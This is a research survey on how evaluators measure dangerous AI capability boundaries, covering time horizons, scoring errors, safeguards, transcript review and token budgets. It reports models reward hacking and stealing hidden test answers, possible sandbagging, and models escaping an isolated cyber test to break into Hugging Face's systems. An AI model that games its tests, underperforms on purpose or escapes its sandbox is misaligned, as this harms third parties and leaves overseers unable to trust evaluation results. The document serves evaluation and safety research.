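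Nguyen and Fithian tested whether longer tasks are steadily harder for models. METR's logistic fit assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption, estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results, and related difficulty to human time with a curve that could bend but never fall. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Models therefore needed much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

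Human working time may be an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model, because long instructions can add minutes for a person without making the task any harder for the model. When Kwa and colleagues watched METR's recordings of 50 human attempts, they found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25 and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

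The flat stretch mainly affects estimates for older models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models in the data, the flexible curve and the standard one nearly coincide. The greater concern for current models is that the longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. If the curve flattened again, a small improvement could push a model's horizon from days to weeks, while a steeper curve could make horizons seem to stall even as models kept getting better.

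Task length can also be mixed up with subject matter. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, points out that only six tasks were in the two-to-four-hour range and most came from cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of them. The post suggests that this had more to do with the subject than the length, and that a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on such contests.

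### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are less messy than most real work. A program scores the result, and the model doesn't have to deal with anyone else. A single mistake rarely does much harm, resources are rarely scarce, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. A real attack on a defended network differs in nearly all of these respects, since the defenders can respond and one mistake may give the attacker away.

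Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 "messiness" factors and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones that take humans equally long. Witkin notes that no model in that study passed more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is long out of date, but the objection also applies to newer tests made up of tidy tasks.

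Automatic scoring adds to the problem because a program can check that code passes tests, but a person still has to decide whether the code is fit to use. METR reports that models' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses them alongside tasks with checkable answers. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

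*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the largest estimate of the gap. It compares benchmark horizons with data on how models perform in everyday work at OpenAI and Google, taken from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and a Google model card. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

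These ratios are less certain than they look. METR had not measured the benchmark horizons, so Naam inferred them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Some of the everyday tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Still, a factor of 33 is far larger than the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for errors in human times, so I expect at least part of the gap to be real.

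METR's defenders reply that the trend holds even if the exact horizons are wrong. Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer. The data were noisy, but together they suggested a similar exponential trend.

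In a reply to readers on Transformer, Witkin argued that this agreement proves little because many of the human times in the other benchmarks are also annotators' guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and developers train their models heavily for all the benchmarks. Witkin is right that the other benchmarks don't independently confirm the trend, but the shared flaws don't show that it is false.

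For a safety decision, the drop in performance on messy tasks matters more than the similar trend. A measured boundary is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve only if the real task is no harder than the test, which is doubtful when the test is tidy.

### Other ways to measure difficulty

For a long task with a fixed sequence of stages, such as AISI's 32-step simulated attack, evaluators can count the steps a model completes. The count shows how far the model got and where it got stuck, even when every run fails. But steps vary in difficulty. A model that stops after step 22 may need only a little more skill to finish, or it may lack an ability that step 23 requires. For the same reason, step counts from different tasks aren't comparable.

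Another option is to rank a model among human experts, for example by the percentage of them it outperforms. This suits open-ended work that has no natural pass mark. But it requires many experts per task, because with only four, a model's rank moves in steps of 25 percentage points. Once the model beats all of them, the ranking doesn't measure by how much.

Comparisons with people also depend on how hard those people tried. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people they had hired, the human 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because so many people gave up early.

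*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* nevertheless uses these human success rates to propose defining the horizon as the longest task at which a model is more reliable than people. By that measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The measure can give absurd results, such as the horizon in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is about 845,000 years. If properly motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes.

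Such swings happen because the measure depends on where two falling curves cross, one for people and one for the model. When the curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either can move the crossing point very far.

Item response theory infers a task's difficulty from which models fail it, without using human times. It can therefore reflect whatever makes a task hard for a model, including things that don't slow a person down. It works best if the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, which is largely true of METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. However, the difficulty scale has no natural units.

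*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units, the way the Celsius scale does. Benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better but, according to the paper, not by how much. If so, claims about the speed of progress are poorly supported, including those based on time horizons. A developer with a fixed capability threshold has an easier problem, because it only needs to know whether a model is above or below one point on the scale. But it still has to find out where the dangerous task falls on that scale, and a general benchmark can't show that.

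### Why one model has many boundaries

Models are much better at some kinds of work than others, relative to people. METR expects a model's horizons across all economically valuable tasks to "range over several orders of magnitude". In some areas a horizon may not mean much, because if success hardly falls as tasks get longer, the task length at which it crosses 50% is close to arbitrary. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's tests of video understanding, where human time was only weakly related to models' success, and to a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of work tasks.

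The differences between areas may be growing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had recently sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way where answers are harder to check.

A single horizon for a mixed set of tasks can hide large differences between kinds of work. Suppose half the tasks in a suite are programming and half are laboratory planning, and a model's 50% horizon is eight hours for programming but only 30 minutes for planning. Suppose also that success falls fairly sharply with task length in both, with a slope of 1.5 in METR's formula. On two-hour tasks, the model succeeds at 95% of the programming and 5% of the planning. The average is 50%, so an evaluator who pools the results will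 report a two-hour horizon, which is wrong for both kinds of work. A mixture like this could also explain much of why GPT-5 always passes some tasks and always fails others.

The error gets worse when a dangerous project needs several skills. If the project requires one two-hour task of each kind, and the results are independent, the pooled figure implies a 25% chance of success, but the real chance is about 5%. If the person using the model can do the planning without help, the chance rises to 95%.

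## When does a run's result reflect what the model can do?

Every method of calculating a boundary starts from a list of passes and failures, some of which are wrong. A false failure is a run that counts as failed for some reason other than the model's inability to do the task. False failures lower the measured boundary, so they can make a dangerous model look safe. A false success is a pass the model got without doing the task as intended. False successes raise the measured boundary, which may then no longer be a lower bound on what the model can do.

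### Why a capable model can fail

Scoring programs often reject correct work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines 150 public runs that five benchmarks of web and desktop work had marked as failures. Two language models independently labelled each run after reading its reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' labels.

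The audit found that 15.3% of the failures did not reflect the agent's ability (95% interval 10.4% to 22%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the scorer rejected the result. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible as set. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data, and others depended on a search engine that had stopped working. WebArena's scorer wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs, while WorkArena's scorer, which checks database records, made no detected errors in 24.

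Suppose a model has a recorded success rate of 40% over 100 runs, and the same error rates apply to its 60 failures. About six of those failures become passes and about three are excluded as broken, which raises the success rate to about 48%. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit doesn't measure how many passes were false.

Evaluators can catch many faulty tasks by running a known correct solution through the scorer. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 excludes 34 of the benchmark's 200 tasks because the original program scored below 90% on its own tests. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating zero passes over many trials as a warning that the task or scorer may be broken before concluding that the model is incapable. Developers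 should take this advice seriously in dangerous-capability tests because zero passes is the result they hope for.

A scorer can also penalise a model for doing too much. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Fable 5.1 passed more correctness checks at higher effort settings, but its overall score fell. Anthropic traced the fall to small, unrequested changes in other files, which the benchmark counts as failures. A project maintainer might reject those changes too, so the rule is defensible, but the lower score doesn't mean the model had become worse at programming.

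Faulty infrastructure is another common reason that a run understates what a model can do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of logs and reviewed other evaluators' findings. They cite work in which tool errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks and adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) has a language model rate each transcript (the full record of a run) from 0 to 3 for such faults. A rating of 2 means the agent worked around a clear fault, and 3 means the fault led to failure. Counting error messages isn't enough to identify these faults, because some tool errors are the model's own mistakes, such as calling a tool with invalid arguments.

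Some runs fail because they run out of tokens or time, so METR checks whether each model had a large enough token budget. Others fail because the model refuses. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish open refusals from "soft" ones, in which the model stops engaging without explanation. A keyword search will find most open refusals, but soft refusals and deliberate underperformance are easy to mistake for inability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a search through 6,390 transcripts for refusals, tool faults and the ways models typically fail.

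### One model, two scores

Safeguards outside the model can cause failures even when the model tries to do the task. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have identical weights. As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable is the public version and Mythos has looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% over 660 trials and Fable scored 55.8% over 990.

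The gap is 5.1 percentage points. If the trials were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 9.9 points, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Anthropic doesn't give a cause beside the scores in the system card. According to a launch-page footnote quoted by the software blogger paddo (2026) in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the gap comes from tasks on which Anthropic's "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened.

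Other evidence makes this explanation credible. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's launch announcement, reports in a note to its benchmark table that Fable scored zero on tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, when safeguards intervened. In other cases, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, completed the affected cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Opus 5 completed the affected biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this probably lowered Fable's results. The previous generation had a similar gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Mythos 5 scored 45% and Fable 5 scored 42%. Digital Applied (2026), citing the June system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials hit a safety refusal and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through.

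paddo adds that the benchmark contains no cyber tasks at all, so the safeguards must have fired on harmless work. That may go too far, since Anthropic's description lists only the subjects that the benchmark emphasises. But "less precise" does suggest that some of the interventions were false alarms.

The 60.9% figure is the better one for locating the model's capability boundary. The 55.8% figure describes the product, and other models may have contributed to it. Anthropic gives a fuller count for Toolathlon, a test of office and data tasks. In 11 of Fable 5.1's 324 trials, a refusal occurred and another model did some or all of the work. Safety filters ended four more trials, which counted as failures. Fable scored 77.8%, and would have scored 79% if all four had passed.

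The effect would probably be much larger on a test of dangerous tasks, where safeguards are supposed to intervene. Anthropic therefore had Mythos 5.1's cyber safeguards off when it measured the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### Passing without doing the task

Some models pass a task by finding the answer instead of working it out. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces two coding models, found that solutions to tasks in all four of the agentic benchmarks it used were available on the web or in the version history stored with the tasks. The developers removed the history before running their tests, then searched the finished runs for cheating and found no significant amount.

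Anthropic takes similar precautions with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. It blocks websites known to discuss the exam, has a model read every transcript, and marks an answer wrong if the tested model looked it up. But reading transcripts may not reveal that the model memorised an answer during training. Mythos 5.1 scored 91% without tools on mathematics questions drawn from papers posted in June 2026, the last month covered by its training data. Anthropic says it can't rule out that some of those papers were in the data.

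Weak scoring can pass work that nobody would use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which software maintainers would have rejected half of the repairs that SWE-bench scored as passing.

Reward hacking can be as blatant as altering the scoring program or recovering hidden answers. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an attempt only if the agent acted on it and its commands show the purpose. It doesn't require the model to state its intention, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. Blocked attempts also count. They are evidence about the model's inclinations, but only successful cheating inflates a score. Attempts can be far more common than successes. During the training of recent Claude models, Anthropic's monitoring flagged attempts to obtain answers or hidden tests in roughly 20 to 28% of episodes on one shared set of tasks. On a large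 family of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in only about 0.06% of episodes.

A test that was secure against last year's models may have loopholes that newer models can find. Anthropic found that around half of its computer-use training environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible. Its earlier checks had missed this partly because they used weaker models, which couldn't find some of the loopholes.

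### The July 2026 incident

The most serious known case of cheating on a capability test happened during a cyber evaluation at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that several of its models had left their isolated test environment, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and taken test solutions. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left its usual cyber filters off to measure their maximum capability. OpenAI believes the models did this only to solve the test.

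A pass that relies on a stolen solution is not evidence that the model could have solved the exercise. But counting it as an ordinary failure would also be misleading, because the models had just compromised a real company, which may be harder than solving the exercise. Evaluators should exclude such runs from the score and report the break-in separately as evidence of a dangerous capability. They also have reason to recheck earlier passes on the same test, because a model that can reach the solutions may have done so before.

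Broken tasks can cause false failures and encourage cheating. CSIS cites a timeline in which models in training at OpenAI cheated weeks before the break-in, after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible.

Cheating can also go unnoticed for some time. An external tester found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its test environment in one of thousands of trials. The tester then searched older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same on that evaluation. Anthropic rates the episode low in severity but acknowledges that its own evaluations hadn't detected it.

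### How evaluators check runs

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible reward hacking. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. If the infrastructure or the task was at fault, METR fixes the problem and restarts the run. A full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get only days with a model before its release, which leaves little time for this kind of review.

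The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns that people who read only a small sample of transcripts can easily miss rare cheating. If a model cheats in 10 of 1,000 runs, someone who reads 50 at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search its old evaluation logs. It found both leaked answers and attempts to game the scoring, and people confirmed each successful case.

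Automatic flags for cheating can be fairly accurate. The language model used by *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) flagged 10 of 11 runs that another benchmark's auditors had independently ruled to be cheating. It missed the eleventh because the incriminating script wasn't in the record it read. Reviewers can't find evidence that is missing from the log, so evaluators need to save the agent's actions, its files and the scorer's output.

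Some errors show up only when evaluators repeat part of the test. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) checks recorded passes against the saved transcript, the scoring code and repeated runs. These checks can expose a pass that looks legitimate but that the benchmark's own scorer doesn't reproduce.

Kirgis and colleagues show how much reviewing agents' logs can change a score. They reviewed logs from the airline tasks in τ-Bench, which tests customer service agents with simulated customers, and looked for mistakes by the simulated customers and errors or ambiguities in the tasks. These faults had led the benchmark to understate performance by nearly 50% on pass^5, a strict measure that counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. Strict measures magnify such faults. If the simulated customer spoiled one run in ten at random, a perfect agent would pass all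 five attempts only 59% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues also list smaller corrections elsewhere, including one for a scoring bug in some of METR's tasks that had caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Reviewers should look for both false failures and false successes, because correcting only one kind can move the score in only one direction. A developer hoping to show that its model is safe has an incentive to look harder for cheating than for broken tasks, since correcting false successes can only lower the score.

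### Counting the same 100 runs

Even after a perfect review, the success rate depends on how evaluators treat the doubtful runs. Suppose a model passes 20 of 100 runs, and reviewers find that 5 of the passes were cheating and 10 of the 80 failures were refusals.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original scores | 20/100 | 20% |
| Count cheating and refusals as failures | 15/100 | 15% |
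| Count cheating as failure, drop refusals | 15/90 | 16.7% |
| Drop both | 15/85 | 17.6% |
| Count cheating as success, drop refusals | 20/90 | 22.2% |
| Count cheating and refusals as successes | 30/100 | 30% |

Dropping runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. This assumption is doubtful if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do honestly, or refuses mainly the most dangerous ones. The 15% is the safest figure for showing what the model has done. To rule out a capability, a cautious evaluator should start from 30%, because the model might have been able to complete all 15 of the doubtful runs.

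The choice of counting rule can change a time horizon considerably. If all 100 runs were on eight-hour tasks and the model's curve had a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example, a 15% success rate would imply a 50% horizon of about 65 minutes, and a 30% rate one of three hours. The counting rule made an even bigger difference to METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A better solution is to repeat the doubtful runs with a version of the model that doesn't refuse and a test with the loophole closed. If four of the ten refused runs and one of the five cheating runs then passed, the success rate would again be 20%, but all 20 passes would be genuine.

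## How far does a larger computing budget move the boundary?

A run can also fail because the model reaches its token limit before it finishes. On long tasks, raising that limit can move a capability boundary by many hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimates that the leading models' 80% time horizon on its cyber tasks is about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. On some other tests, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual makes almost no difference.

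### Giving the same models more tokens

The best evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), a study by AISI researchers. It measured how scores change with inference compute, which is the computing a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. The main experiment tested three successive Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs), FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model that can answer repeatedly could guess the right option.

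They also reanalysed earlier AISI data from two cyber tests. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text, and five had attempted The Last Ones. The study covers 12 models in total across its seven tests.

The protocol gave the models more room to work, with token caps ranging from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. The caps covered the tokens a model read as well as those it wrote, so a model that reread its earlier work at every step used up its allowance quickly. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced its earlier steps with a summary and continued.

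In the main experiment, models could also submit up to 999 answers per run. After each answer, the model received a prompt to refine it or try something different. A second language model ended the run if three or more answers in a row seemed equivalent.

Each model ran every task five times under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the feedback confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In the other, it showed whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. The cyber tests used only the second kind of feedback.

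### Reading a success curve

A cumulative success curve shows how performance grows with the number of tokens used. For run i, let s_i be the best score the model reaches and κ_i the number of tokens it has used when it first reaches that score. With N runs, the height of the curve at t tokens is:

y(t) = (1/N) × (the sum of s_i over all runs with κ_i ≤ t)

On a pass-or-fail test, y(t) is the share of runs that succeed within t tokens. An ordinary benchmark score is one point on this curve.

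McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the curve is still rising when the tokens run out:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

Suppose 40% of runs have succeeded by 5 million tokens and 43% by the 10-million-token cap. Dividing the 3-point difference by log10(2), or about 0.301, gives a g of about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers treat a curve as having levelled off when g is below 1.

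A curve that is still rising at the cap gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Some of the runs that the cap cut short would have succeeded with more tokens, and under this scoring rule a larger budget can't undo a success. The curve doesn't show how much higher the capability boundary would be at a larger cap, because its slope could change just past the current one.

The test for "still rising" is also easy to pass. On the capture-the-flag exercises, each model made 355 runs, so two successes in the second half of the budget were enough to put g above 1. On FrontierMath, which had only 12 tasks in this study, one late success was enough.

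If scores stop rising as the token budget grows, that doesn't prove the model has reached its limit. On SWE-Bench Pro without feedback, 92% of runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 8% used up their tokens. Raising the token cap can't help much if the model stops before reaching it, but a different scaffold might lead it to keep searching.

Researchers usually derive the whole curve from runs made at one large budget. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, does the same, and notes that its curves don't show what agents would do if told to work within each smaller budget. In a July post on measuring ability, METR (2026) compares this to how a person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's. It recommends telling both people and models their budget, though it doesn't know how large the effect is. A model that knew it had only a million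 tokens might skip some checks and finish sooner, so the low end of a curve may understate what models can achieve with small budgets.

### Where the extra tokens helped

McFadyen and colleagues compared performance at their caps with performance at budgets typical of published evaluations. Where those budgets vary, the gains below are measured from the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain |
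|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large averages combine very different results across models, with spreads of 11 and 10 points. The FrontierMath gain also amounts to only about one and a half tasks out of 12.

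Software work is sensitive to budget, even though the gains on the software benchmarks were small. The caps were less than twice the top of the usual budget range, which was already generous. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Many published Terminal-Bench scores probably come from budgets nearer the low end, since the median time limit is 15 minutes and the 7.3 million figure corresponds to the longest limit, 3.3 hours. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens.

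On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's performance levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. An agent has no such check in a medical conversation. But McFadyen and colleagues caution that the scaffold or the scoring could also have limited the models.

On the capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models were still improving at the 50 million cap. On The Last Ones, three of the five were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low number of steps and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview at a high one, so a flat curve can mean either that a weak model is stuck or that a strong one has little left to do.

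AISI had found signs of this a few months earlier, in tests with Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) compares models released in November 2025 with earlier ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (cycles in which the model acts and sees the result). The older models had usually gained little from extra budget, because they lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes. The newer ones made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, no run succeeded until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

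Those results came from a subset of each organisation's private tasks. AISI says the samples are large enough to show that budget matters but too small to give precise success rates. It also can't fully separate the effect of the models from that of the scaffolds.

Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested models on AISI's simulated company networks and found that increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. An attacker needs no special skill to get a gain like this, because it comes from letting the same agent run longer.

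In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Using 25 times as many tokens adds 25 points, so if the trend continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

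### What newer models do with the extra tokens

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model can "unlock", which means solving them in at least two separate runs. This threshold excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is how often the model solves the tasks it has unlocked, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to do so.

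Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. On the capture-the-flag exercises, the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to unlock a task of average difficulty. The difference was 63 points on FrontierMath, 25 on Terminal-Bench and under 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. On the capture-the-flag exercises, Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, reach and reliability both improved most on the harder tasks.

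Efficiency improved less consistently, so the researchers attribute progress mainly to reach and reliability. But the efficiency gains were substantial for cyberattacks. Their regression implies that the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the exercises each could solve. On only the exercises that every model had unlocked, it needed about 40% as many. A more efficient model can fit longer tasks under the same cap, so its boundary can rise at a small budget even if it doesn't at a very large one.

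Extra tokens can partly make up for less training. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of a model answering graduate-level science questions, which needed 1.6 million tokens instead of about 111,000 to match a model trained with ten times as much computing. But MIRI also found that, for a given amount of training compute, extra tokens eventually stop helping. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 similarly levelled off earlier than most of their successors.

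Newer models gain more from large budgets, so the choice of budget also affects how fast progress appears. AISI had estimated that horizons on its cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, with 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released in the year to July 2026, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's report on AISI's findings gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

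Newer models do better on average, but AISI reports that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Which tasks a token cap cuts off

Tasks that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any model had needed, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber exercises, and found a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. As a rough guide, AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week-long task billions.

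The exponent fits those figures best if it describes human time as a function of tokens:

h = h0 × (T / T0)^γ, with γ between 0.7 and 1.0

Here T is the number of tokens needed for a task that takes a person time h, and T0 is the number for a reference task of length h0. This version implies that an hour-long task needs 60 to 350 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The reverse reading, in which tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7 to 1.0, implies only 18 to 60 times as many, which is much further from the jump from thousands to millions.

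If a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens, which is consistent with AISI's "millions", the formula gives the longest typical task that fits under each cap.

| Token cap | Longest task, γ = 0.7 | Longest task, γ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1.2 hours | 1.25 hours |
| 10 million | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| 50 million | 9.5 hours | 25 hours |
| 100 million | 15 hours | 50 hours |

These numbers are rough, but they are broadly consistent with AISI's time horizons of about two hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The Last Ones, which would take a human an estimated 20 hours, should need between 40 million and 140 million tokens. In practice, no model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million.

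Individual tasks can be far from the trend, and a cap of 2.5 million tokens excludes some long tasks but not others. AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview solved all six of its longest exercises, each of which takes experts eight hours or more, on every attempt under that cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it, so its failures on the sixth task reflected the budget rather than the model's ability.

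The data also leave out tasks that no model solved. If a long task needs 200 million tokens and the evaluators stop at 50 million, it never appears on the chart. The long tasks that do appear are likely to be the ones that need fewer tokens, so the real token requirement may rise more steeply than the fitted line.

In mathematics, token use grew more slowly with human solving time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* found that GPT-5.4's generated tokens per correct answer grew as human solving time to the power 0.644, so doubling the human time multiplied the tokens by about 1.6, compared with 2 to 2.7 in AISI's relationship. The analysis included only problems that the model solved at least half the time and counted only generated tokens. Total tokens grow faster than generated tokens when a model rereads a long history at every step, which may explain part of the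 difference.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to describing all of this as a benefit of extra compute. Over a certain range, it argues, models use more tokens on bigger tasks much as people use more hours, and the cost stays a constant fraction of what a person would charge. On this view, a large budget often just lets a model finish the job. The distinction is useful for forecasting, but an evaluator who stops a capable model halfway through a task will record a failure either way.

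### One long run or many short ones

Evaluators can use a fixed token budget for one long run (serial use) or split it among several independent runs (parallel use). McFadyen and colleagues compared one run capped at the full budget with ten runs each capped at a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where success meant scoring above the median. The gains were smaller on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro (about 3 points each) and Terminal-Bench (about 6). On those three benchmarks, ten short runs overtook one long run only near the cap, because each run needed enough tokens to start making progress. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than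 with one long one.

Repeated attempts also give a faulty scorer more chances to accept a wrong answer. The researchers used two stronger models to check the language model that graded Humanity's Last Exam, and found one false pass among 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, ten attempts would add at most about half a percentage point, so false passes can't explain the 19-point gain.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* why long and short runs aren't interchangeable. Successful runs on any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale, so the task's success rate follows a fairly steep S-curve as the token budget grows. The smooth curve for a whole benchmark comes from averaging many such tasks. If successes on a task cluster around 30 million tokens, a hundred runs of 1 million tokens each will probably all fail.

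*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' token use varies widely between runs at the same problem, and that the more expensive runs aren't more accurate. But a twofold difference in cost is small on a logarithmic scale, and a run may be expensive because the agent has stopped making progress. The finding is also about how many tokens a run uses, not how many the evaluator allows, and a higher allowance can help even if the longest runs often fail.

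### Which budget should a safety test use?

McFadyen and colleagues argue that evaluators need to measure performance at large budgets, which indicates what well-funded actors could achieve, and at small budgets, which indicates what people with little money could achieve. As tokens get cheaper, more people can afford the large budgets.

The runs in these studies are fairly cheap. At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At similar prices, a billion-token run would cost around $1,000. Many criminals could afford that, so a result at 50 million tokens is quite informative about ordinary attackers as well as states. Evaluators pay more because they need many runs. Five runs at each of 107 tasks, the size of one of the evaluations that Jorgensen and colleagues analysed, would cost over $5,000 per model at AISI's average price.

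Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets, where hardly any runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

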